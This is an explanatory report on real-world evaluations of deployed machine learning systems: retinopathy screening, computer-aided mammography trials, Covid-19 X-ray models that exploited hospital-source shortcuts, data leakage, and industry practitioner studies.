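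Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, did this kind of monitoring after the software had screened more than 600,000 patients there. In a random sample of 4,537 patients, its sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded all the severe cases it missed as moderate, which is still high enough for a referral. Many of the researchers work for Google, but the random sample makes this good evidence that the software's grading remained accurate in large-scale use.

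Most of that use has been in India. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* also gives a worldwide total of more than 600,000 screenings. The company has licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide 6 million free screenings over 10 years. It has also worked with the Thai health ministry on cost-effectiveness and ways to use the software in public hospitals.

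A separate registration, *Expansion of integrated AI solution for diabetic retinopathy screening in Thailand*, describes a planned study of AI screening with 34,500 patients in 13 health districts. The main outcomes are the share of referred patients who attend and the system's cost, downtime and failure rate, according to a website that carries the registration (Syfrah, 2022). These outcomes cover much of what went wrong in the 11 clinics.

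Trials elsewhere suggest that an immediate result can help patients reach a specialist. In Rwanda, 51.5% of referred patients attended when they got an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) reports a similar benefit across several studies, but notes that those studies lack data on ungradable images. The benefit may therefore be smaller in clinics like the worst-affected ones in Thailand, where many patients would leave without an immediate result.

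## Computer-aided mammography: two generations, two results

Radiologists have used two generations of software to help them find cancer in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The first went on sale in the United States in 1998, and two large field studies found no clear benefit from it. The second uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and it helped radiologists find more cancers in a randomized trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women. Software could therefore help with the task, even though the first products had failed. But the software was not the only thing that had changed, so it is harder to say why the second generation did better.

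### Approval on the evidence of missed cancers

In June 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker M1000, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system made by R2 Technology of California. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the system was meant to draw a radiologist's attention to suspicious areas after the first reading. The radiologist read the film as usual, then looked at the computer's marks on a display, went back to those areas and decided whether any needed more tests.

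Oncology News International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reports that in studies ImageChecker raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. R2's own research suggested that radiologists overlooked up to 15% of breast cancers and that the software detected up to 85% of those, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). Edward Sickles, who led breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told the magazine that the $179,500 system was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

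Much of the early evidence for CAD came from old mammograms. *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003) shows how researchers built a test from them. They collected 377 mammograms that radiologists had read as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before the women were diagnosed with cancer. Three radiologists reviewed the mammograms and found that 177 already showed enough at the cancer's location to warrant more tests. If software marks such a spot, it has detected a cancer that a radiologist missed.

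But the radiologist also has to believe the computer's mark. Robert Nishikawa and colleagues designed an experiment, described in Health Imaging's *AJR*, because earlier studies had not shown that radiologists could recognize when the computer was right. The FDA-approved claims for ImageChecker were worded as possibilities. The 2002 version says the system "could result in earlier detection of up to 23.4%" of cancers found by screening in women with a recent earlier mammogram, according to beudamed's *P970058 S012*, a copy of the FDA record.

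A test of a rival product, Second Look, gave an early sign that computer-aided mammography could increase recalls. Ten radiologists recalled 18.1% of women for more tests when they saw the software's marks and 15.1% when they did not, according to Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*.

American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report these figures in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* and put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year. Radiologists had made little use of CAD in the three years after its approval, so the higher payment was probably the main reason it spread.

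### Two field studies

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first large field study in 2007. They analyzed 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using ImageChecker during that time, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after. Ridley (2007) reported the findings and the reaction to them in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*.

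Lehman and colleagues used a later and larger set of 625,625 digital mammograms, which 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of them. In both studies, researchers used cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with cancer within about a year of screening.

| | 2007 study, before CAD | 2007 study, after CAD | 2015 study, without CAD | 2015 study, with CAD |
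|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

In the 2007 study, after facilities introduced CAD, they recalled about 31 more women and performed about three more biopsies per 1,000 women screened, while the number of cancers found barely changed. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Across all 43 facilities, the AUROC of the radiologists' readings was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

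In the 2015 study, CAD was no longer associated with extra recalls, but there was still no overall gain in detection. The only significant increase associated with CAD was in ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal growth confined to the milk ducts that may or may not become invasive cancer. Radiologists found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 with CAD and 0.9 without it.

Lehman and colleagues also compared 107 radiologists' readings with CAD to the same radiologists' readings without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. This comparison removes differences in skill between radiologists, but the researchers advise caution because it covers only a subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD more for difficult mammograms.

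### How false marks cancel a gain

In the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues discuss, CAD helps a radiologist find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women. For the same 1,000 women, the software also makes 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, and the radiologist has to dismiss nearly all of them while acting on the correct mark.

Reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a selected set of images under test conditions, make this much easier. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* reports one in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 with cancers that screening had missed. With CAD, they identified cancer in 42% of the readings where it was present, compared with 32% without CAD. The software made 340 marks, and about one in 19 was on a cancer. In ordinary screening, at best one mark in a few thousand reveals an overlooked cancer. Even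 in the reader study, the recall rate for women without cancer rose from 17% to 24% with CAD.

A radiologist may also take the absence of a mark as reassurance. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if it contained no calcium deposits and the software had left it unmarked.

Suppose five of 1,000 women have cancer and a radiologist working alone would find four of them. The software marks the fifth, and the radiologist acts on such a mark half the time, which adds 0.5 cancers on average. But the software fails to mark 20% of the cancers the radiologist would have found alone, and the radiologist dismisses half of those, which loses 0.4 on average. The net gain is 0.1 cancers per 1,000 women, far too small to detect in most studies. If the radiologist also acts on 1% of 3,000 false marks, up to 30 more women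 are recalled, which is close to the rise in the 2007 study.

Radiologists could avoid those recalls by ignoring almost every mark, but they would also lose most of the benefit. This may have happened between the two studies. Lehman and colleagues cite another large reader study in which the marks had no overall effect on radiologists' decisions.

### The defenders' objections

Some radiologists and the company that then owned R2 rejected the 2007 results. Stephen Feig, a radiologist, told Ridley that DCIS had risen from 28.1% to 37.4% of the cancers found. He saw this as a move toward earlier detection because, he said, most DCIS found by mammography would become invasive. Fenton replied that many of these growths may develop so slowly that they would never be diagnosed in a woman's lifetime, or that ordinary mammography would catch them later at an early invasive stage. Neither field study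 followed women long enough to settle this.

Tommy Cupples, who had studied CAD himself, said the study should have measured the size and stage of the tumors. This was a fair criticism, and Fenton's group addressed it in 2011. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, they found that CAD was not associated with any improvement in the size, stage or lymph node status of invasive cancers.

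Other critics said that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD and that the facilities without it had older patients and more experienced radiologists. Fenton answered that the seven facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months and that leaving out the first three months changed the results little. Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and still found no benefit. The differences between facilities are a more serious problem, because nobody assigned mammograms to CAD at random.

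The 2007 study also used early software. R2 improved it during the study period, and in April 2000 the FDA approved a version that made fewer unnecessary marks. The 2015 study covers later years and digital images, so outdated software is a weaker explanation for its results.

Sensitivity can understate a gain in studies like these, because the researchers count only cancers diagnosed within a year. If radiologists find 80 of 100 such cancers without CAD, and CAD helps them find 10 more that would otherwise have surfaced in the second year, sensitivity becomes 90 out of 110. It rises by only about two points, although radiologists found 12.5% more cancers. The detection rate does not have this flaw, and in the 2015 study it was 4.1 per 1,000 women both with and without CAD.

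### The Swedish trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening program. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could select the scans that needed a second reader. Transpara, a commercial deep-learning product, scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas, as CAD had done. Transpara's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans (The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

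The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to two radiologists without software. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, a 29% increase. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. We would expect a reduction of that size if about one scan in eight went to two readers and the rest to one, since 1,000 scans would then need 1,125 readings instead of 2,000.

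False alarms did not rise noticeably with the software. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that, in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with the software and 2.0% without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive result.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. They include cancers that the radiologists missed and cancers that grew afterward. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

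| | With software | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the software would not raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met this goal but did not establish a reduction. AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, presents the reduction as certain, but the difference of about 11 women, roughly 82 against 93, could be due to chance.

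The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Per 1,000 women, the software group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have become dangerous. There is some support for a benefit, because most were small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes, and sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for DCIS. The trial did not measure deaths, but later screening rounds could help settle the question, since cancers found early should then be missing from the next round.

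### Why the results differ

Better accuracy is probably part of the explanation. In the reader study with 19 radiologists, the older software marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases, so it could not have distinguished low-risk women from high-risk ones. The version of Transpara used in MASAI could, and in Norwegian data it gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening. Accuracy and workflow are hard to separate because only fairly accurate software can be used to choose which scans get a second reader.

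Reader studies still overstate the newer software's performance. *ESR Essentials*, a European guidance paper, reports pooled AUROCs from such studies of 0.87 for deep-learning systems and 0.81 for human readers. When researchers instead compared the software with the original readings of consecutive screening cases, the two performed about equally well.

The screening programs also differed. American facilities usually had one reader and recalled about 10% of women, while the Swedish program had two readers and recalled about 2%. Adding a second reader, even without software, raises detection by 4% to 14%. In MASAI, the scans most likely to show cancer still went to two radiologists, who could also see what the software had highlighted.

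First-generation software did better in that kind of program too. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomized trial with 31,057 women in which one reader with CAD found almost as many cancers as two readers without it, but recalled slightly more women. This suggests the old software could help in some settings and that part of the contrast comes from the programs and study designs. But in MASAI, screening with AI found more cancers than two readers did, so better software or the new way of assigning readers probably accounts for some of the difference.

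Deep learning also gave good results in the ScreenTrustCAD study, where two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's results. Scans that the software scored highly went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than ordinary double reading. Highlights cannot explain that result, because the radiologists did not see any on their first reading.

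Testing software before adopting it can stop a weak product from spreading, though it does not make the software more accurate. In a 2015 commentary summarized by MDedge, Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare coverage of CAD and argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies have shown that it works in practice. Results in routine use could still be worse than in a trial, because a trial may bring closer supervision and more motivated staff.

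MASAI, like the randomized trials of sepsis alerts, tested the software and the workflow together. Researchers could separate their effects by giving radiologists in the same program only the scores, only the highlights, or both. An American clinic with one reader per mammogram would need its own trial, because it has no second reading to eliminate.

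## Covid-19 imaging models and learning the source of the scan

Each hospital's scanner, file settings and way of positioning patients leave traces in its X-rays. If one hospital has many more sick patients than another, a neural network can use these traces as a shortcut to predict disease. Many of the Covid-19 models that researchers published in 2020 may have mainly detected where a scan came from, whereas the mammography and eye-screening products at least detected signs of disease.

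### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The problem was known before the pandemic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana for external validation. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, but in only 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans.

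A network trained on scans from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out scans from the two hospitals combined and 0.82 on scans from Indiana. Its AUROC was also lower on scans from each training hospital alone, at 0.81 for Mount Sinai and 0.73 for NIH. The combined score was higher because it included comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, which a network can get right by giving every Mount Sinai scan a higher score.

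Ranking the scans by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.86. This ranking has only two scores, one per hospital, so its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. In the combined test set, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai (the sensitivity) and about 80% of the other scans came from NIH (the specificity), which average 86%.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital a scan came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. The network used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but it could also identify the hospital without them. In a sample of NIH scans, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

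A model can learn the source of a scan even when all the data come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A model that recognized the scanner would therefore score better in validation at that hospital.

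### How the shortcut raises a score

Suppose developers collect 500 scans with a disease and 500 without it. Hospital A supplies 90% of the positive scans and hospital B supplies 90% of the negative ones. The model detects only which hospital a scan came from, and labels every scan from A positive and every scan from B negative.

| Test set | Positive scans | Negative scans | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
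| Both hospitals, mixed as in training | 450 from A, 50 from B | 50 from A, 450 from B | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Hospital A only | 500 from A | 500 from A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

In the second test the model labels every scan positive, so it is no better than chance.

Zech and colleagues created a similar imbalance with real scans. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. They changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

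| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC at the two training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Making NIH the hospital with more pneumonia had a similar effect, which is strong evidence that the imbalance itself inflated the internal score. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the scans there showed pneumonia. That shortage also makes it hard to interpret two encouraging results, in which networks trained at a single hospital did almost as well in Indiana as at that hospital.

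### Covid-19 scans from one source, healthy scans from another

Early in the pandemic there were few Covid-19 scans to train on. Many developers took their positive scans from one collection and their negative scans from another, so a scan's source perfectly predicted whether it was positive. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers who investigated these models, calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). These developers also couldn't use the simplest check, testing the model within each source, because no source had both kinds of scan.

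DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The positive scans were 408 images that other researchers had gathered from the web, mostly by cropping figures out of scientific papers. The negative scans were the 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used. DeGrave's team built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

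| Training data | AUROC on held-out scans | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images from papers and the web, plus NIH scans | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.76 cut the margin over chance roughly in half, from 0.49 to 0.26. The Allen School article incorrectly describes this as accuracy falling by half. The Valencia networks lost even more of their margin. Although their scans came from one region, the negative ones were all from a single hospital, while the positive ones were from several hospitals and a different period, so a network could still use those differences to tell them apart.

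DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on the outside data. The two datasets also defined a Covid-19 case differently, since many patients in Valencia had a positive laboratory test but may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop persisted when the team counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which show how much each part of an image affects the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a different kind of network to make negative scans resemble positive ones. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the image borders.

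Neither method can prove that a feature changes the diagnosis, so the researchers edited some scans by hand. They swapped the left-right markers in one pair of scans, one positive and one negative. The predicted odds of Covid-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative scan and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive scans, also raised the predicted odds.

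*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published models, including COVID-Net. All had AUROCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but they did clearly worse on outside data and could not distinguish between the kinds of patients a hospital would see. Clinicians reviewed 500 saliency maps and found that they often emphasized bones and soft tissue instead of the lungs.

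These failures probably affected few patients. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed Covid-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had apparently installed COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. The evidence therefore shows an accuracy gap between datasets but little about harm in hospitals.

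### What the reviews found

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed models of all kinds, including ones based on blood tests and symptoms. By April 7, 2020, they had screened 4,909 titles and included 51 studies with 66 models, 34 of which diagnosed the disease from medical images. They rated every model at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use. The most common faults were unrepresentative control patients, overfitting, vague reporting and the exclusion of patients whose outcome was not yet known.

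Some of the studies were tiny. Developers built one model for severe disease in children from data on 105 patients, only eight of them severely ill, and it got a perfect score on those same patients. The review grew as more models appeared, and *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records* cites a later version that covers 145 models.

A separate review covered only models that used chest X-rays or CT scans. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites it as showing a lack of clinically viable models. The reviewers found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020, judged 415 relevant from their titles and abstracts, and kept the 62 that described their methods well enough to reproduce. They considered none of the 62 models ready for clinical use. Of the 62 papers, 48 used only internal validation, and 55 had a high risk of bias in at least one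 respect.

Sixteen of the 62 papers took their control scans from a collection of pneumonia patients aged one to five, often without mentioning their ages. A network trained on those scans and on scans of adults with Covid-19 can score well by distinguishing children from adults. The reviewers also describe an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from the images and found that a network could still identify which collection a scan came from, with an AUROC of at least 0.92.

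A high risk of bias means that a study's design could have inflated its result, but it does not prove that the model fails. A better test might have shown that some of the models worked. The second review also excluded papers from leading journals because they lacked full documentation of their methods. Together, the reviews establish that almost no one in 2020 had shown that a Covid-19 imaging model was ready for patients, but they do not rule out that some models could have helped.

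### Data leakage

Shortcuts are closely related to data leakage, which occurs when a model's training or test data contain information that would not be available in real use. The antibiotic orders that raised the Epic sepsis scores are one example. In imaging, a common form of leakage is overlap between the training and test sets. Developers may put one scan of a patient in the training set and another in the test set, or combine public collections without realizing that one already contains another. The reviewers of imaging models found a paper whose "external" test set included the data used to train the model.

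Even a modest overlap matters. Suppose a model is right about 70% of new scans, but a fifth of the 1,000 scans in its test set are copies of training scans, which it has memorized. It gets all 200 copies right and 560 of the other 800, for a reported accuracy of 76%. (Language models can have the same problem, called benchmark contamination, when test questions appear in their training text.)

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews that had found such errors across many scientific fields. The reviews found problems in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry, 11 of 58 in software engineering and all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Each review chose its own papers and standards, so the survey is better evidence that the errors are widespread than of how often they occur in each field.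 Kapoor and Narayanan also count all 62 of the Covid-19 imaging papers, although the reviewers mostly criticized their data and design and identified only one that had tested a model on its own training data.

### Shortcuts that also work at the next hospital

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data. Suppose a model labels a scan as Covid-19 whenever it comes from a portable scanner, and the developers' hospital uses portable scanners for 90% of its Covid-19 patients and 10% of everyone else. If the outside hospital uses them in the same proportions, the model will be 90% accurate at both hospitals without detecting any disease.

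Wynants and colleagues list a model with an AUROC of 0.996 in an external validation with Covid-19 cases from China and controls from the United States. A model that had learned only to tell the two countries' scans apart would also have scored almost perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well on outside scans as on scans from their own dataset. Staff often X-ray patients from front to back if they are too ill to stand, and from back to front otherwise, so the direction can indicate how sick someone is. The researchers conclude that even the remaining AUROC of 0.76 partly reflects shortcuts, and that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of Covid-19. That share is a rough estimate, since they did not measure how much each shortcut contributed.

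A shortcut that works everywhere can still make a model useless. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model that detects the tube may score well at every hospital yet miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Finding and removing shortcuts

Developers can train a model to ignore a shortcut they know about. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), Janizek and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia without its predictions depending on the direction of the X-ray. It did better on another hospital's scans than a network with standard training. But this approach cannot remove the effect of the source when all the positive scans come from one collection and all the negative ones from another, because removing everything that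 distinguishes the collections would also remove the signs of disease.

Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate positive scans from negative ones, a model trained on that dataset can use the same property. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can find only shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

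Models trained on public X-ray collections still lose accuracy on outside data. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the best networks had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 on held-out scans from four collections. On other collections, precision averaged over all thresholds fell by as much as 0.41. Differences in how common each condition was may explain part of that fall.

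At least one Covid-19 model kept its accuracy on outside data. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.82 on later patients from the model's own source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets, with the same threshold throughout. DeGrave and colleagues' networks scored 0.99 on held-out scans but did worse than this model on outside data. The 2022 model still caught only 45% to 52% of Covid-19 cases, too few for a hospital to use it in place of a laboratory test.

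## What surveys and practitioner interviews found in industry

Outside researchers have tested many medical models, but businesses rarely allow such tests. Most public knowledge about machine learning in industry therefore comes from companies' own reports and interviews with their engineers. These sources broadly agree on what goes wrong, and a few companies have measured whether a more accurate model improves sales. These sources cannot show what share of projects fails, although figures such as 87% circulate widely.

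### Problems from data collection to daily use

Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence reviewed published accounts of machine learning in use, in fields from banking to space exploration, in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2022). They drew on case studies of single projects, industry reviews and papers by developers looking back on past work, nearly all from the previous five years. They sorted the problems by stage of work and added a group of concerns that can affect any stage.

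| Stage | Typical problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Scattered records, missing labels, too few experts to supply them | Atlanta's fire inspection system needed data from 12 sources |
| Model learning | Computing costs, limited hardware, models that are hard to interpret | Engineers on the Europa Clipper spacecraft chose simple methods that need little computing power |
| Verification | Scores that do not reflect the business goal, unrealistic simulations | A radio controller tested on the ground could not cope with conditions in orbit |
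| Deployment | Monitoring, changing data, updates that disrupt users | Developers of a system for two US police departments had to build their own monitoring tools |
| Any stage | Ethics, law, users' trust, security | Most doctors in a study in rural China could not use a diagnosis tool productively |

Atlanta's fire department wanted to know which buildings to inspect first. The developers of its system, Firebird, combined fire records, business licenses, household data and other sources. They matched the records by location, but the sources formatted and sometimes spelled addresses differently. The developers had to spend a great deal of time correcting the addresses before they could train a model.

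The radio controller, a learning system, ran a radio unit on the International Space Station. Its developers tested it at length in an emulated environment on the ground and used the results to choose many of its settings. Conditions on the station were so much harsher that the team could run only some of its planned experiments. This resembles the accuracy gap in the hospital studies, except that the hospital models had been tested on patients from another hospital rather than under artificial conditions.

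Brilliant Doctor, a Chinese diagnosis tool, fit poorly into doctors' workflow because its designers had not allowed for the clinics' screen sizes or the other software doctors were using. Firebird's developers avoided a similar problem by designing the display around what fire officers and inspectors found useful.

Paleyes and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues showing that an update that makes a model more accurate can still make people and the model perform worse together. Suppose a doctor has learned that a model is reliable for young patients but not for old ones. If a new version reverses this pattern, the doctor will trust it in the wrong cases, even if it makes fewer errors overall.

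The survey is a good catalog of what can go wrong, but it depends on what teams chose to publish. Teams that abandoned a project have less reason to write about it, and their companies may not let them. Successful teams also leave things out. According to a blog post about their work, *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019), Airbnb's engineers admitted that their failed attempts outnumbered the successful ones. Paleyes and colleagues do not rank the problems by severity, and the number of examples at each stage is weak evidence of how common problems are at that stage.

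### Keeping a model running

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning systems commonly bring "massive ongoing maintenance costs". Technical debt is a programmer's term for quick solutions that save time now but create more work later.

Machine learning systems are expensive to maintain partly because their parts depend on one another. Sculley and colleagues call this "changing anything changes everything". *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of changing a default value from 0 to −1. In an ordinary program, this might affect one calculation, but it can alter many predictions from a model trained when missing values appeared as 0. If other models use those predictions as inputs, the errors spread.

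Other costs come from programs that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge, and from feedback loops, in which a model influences the data that later trains it. All ten researchers worked at Google and wrote from experience there. They explain well why maintenance can be expensive, but they do not establish how much a typical company spends.

Shankar and colleagues covered more companies, interviewing 18 machine learning engineers for 45 to 75 minutes each about how they built, tested, launched and monitored models. The engineers worked on products such as self-driving cars, advertising and banking software. A third were at companies with fewer than 100 employees and a third at companies with 1,000 or more. The researchers grouped the answers into themes as they went, and few new themes were emerging by the sixteenth interview.

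The researchers had expected engineers to automate most of the work after launch, but found that it still took a lot of manual effort and teamwork. Software usually collected the data and retrained the model on a schedule, while people decided which experiments to run, checked the results and responded when something broke. Many teams released a new model to a small share of users first, then to larger groups, and asked product managers and other experts for their views at each step. They also kept updating their test data to cover important groups of users.

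These practices are more thorough than a single test on held-out data and resemble the staged testing some hospitals use. The engineers' monitoring systems, like sepsis alerts, produced so many warnings that staff grew tired of them, and some engineers muted them.

The sample leans toward experienced engineers on the American West Coast, where 12 of the 18 worked. All 18 had been responsible for a model in use, so the study provides little evidence about teams that never launched one. The themes also depend on the researchers' judgment. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier account of the interviews, listed speed, validation and version tracking as the keys to success. The 2024 paper replaces validation with visibility to the whole team.

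Engineers may also miss problems before launch. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 people who build computer vision models and gave them all the same scenario, in which a model might be faulty. The participants searched for faults in very different ways, overlooked some kinds of failure and generally did not use the testing tools researchers had developed for this. The shared scenario makes their answers easier to compare, but they may work differently on their own products, with more time and colleagues to help.

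*It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) reports on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe, conducted between December 2024 and March 2025, about the engineering changes required to turn a prototype into a product. Data scientists often use notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results, for early experiments. The participants had a median of four years' experience, less than the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed, and they included academics and product leads.

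### Why projects fail, according to their builders

RAND, an American research organization, asked about failure directly. For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), its researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience of building models. They identified five main causes:

- People misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem that the model should solve.
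- The organization lacks the data to train a good model.
- The organization cares more about using the newest technology than about solving a real problem.
- It lacks the infrastructure to manage its data and run finished models.
- The problem is too difficult for current AI.

According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, a project can produce a useless model when leaders lack technical knowledge and developers lack knowledge of the business. The model ends up solving a slightly different problem from the one the company has.

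For example, suppose a shop buys a product for $8 and can sell either 100 units at $10 or 70 units at $12. A model built to maximize sales correctly recommends $10, which earns the shop a profit of $200, but $12 would have earned $280. Testing the model's sales forecasts would not reveal the mistake, because the forecasts are right.

The interviewees were engineers, which may partly explain their emphasis on leaders. Engineers are likely to know when managers give unclear instructions, and less likely to notice or mention their own mistakes. Managers might have given different reasons for the same failures. In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, Arvind Karunakaran, who studies companies' in-house AI projects, traces problems to early interactions between developers and other employees. This agrees with RAND's finding about miscommunication but doesn't blame one side.

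### Where the studies agree

| Study | Evidence | Main limit on its conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Sculley and colleagues | Experience at Google | One very large company |
| Paleyes and colleagues | Published reports from many industries | Teams chose what to publish |
| Shankar and colleagues | Interviews with 18 engineers | All had worked on a model in use |
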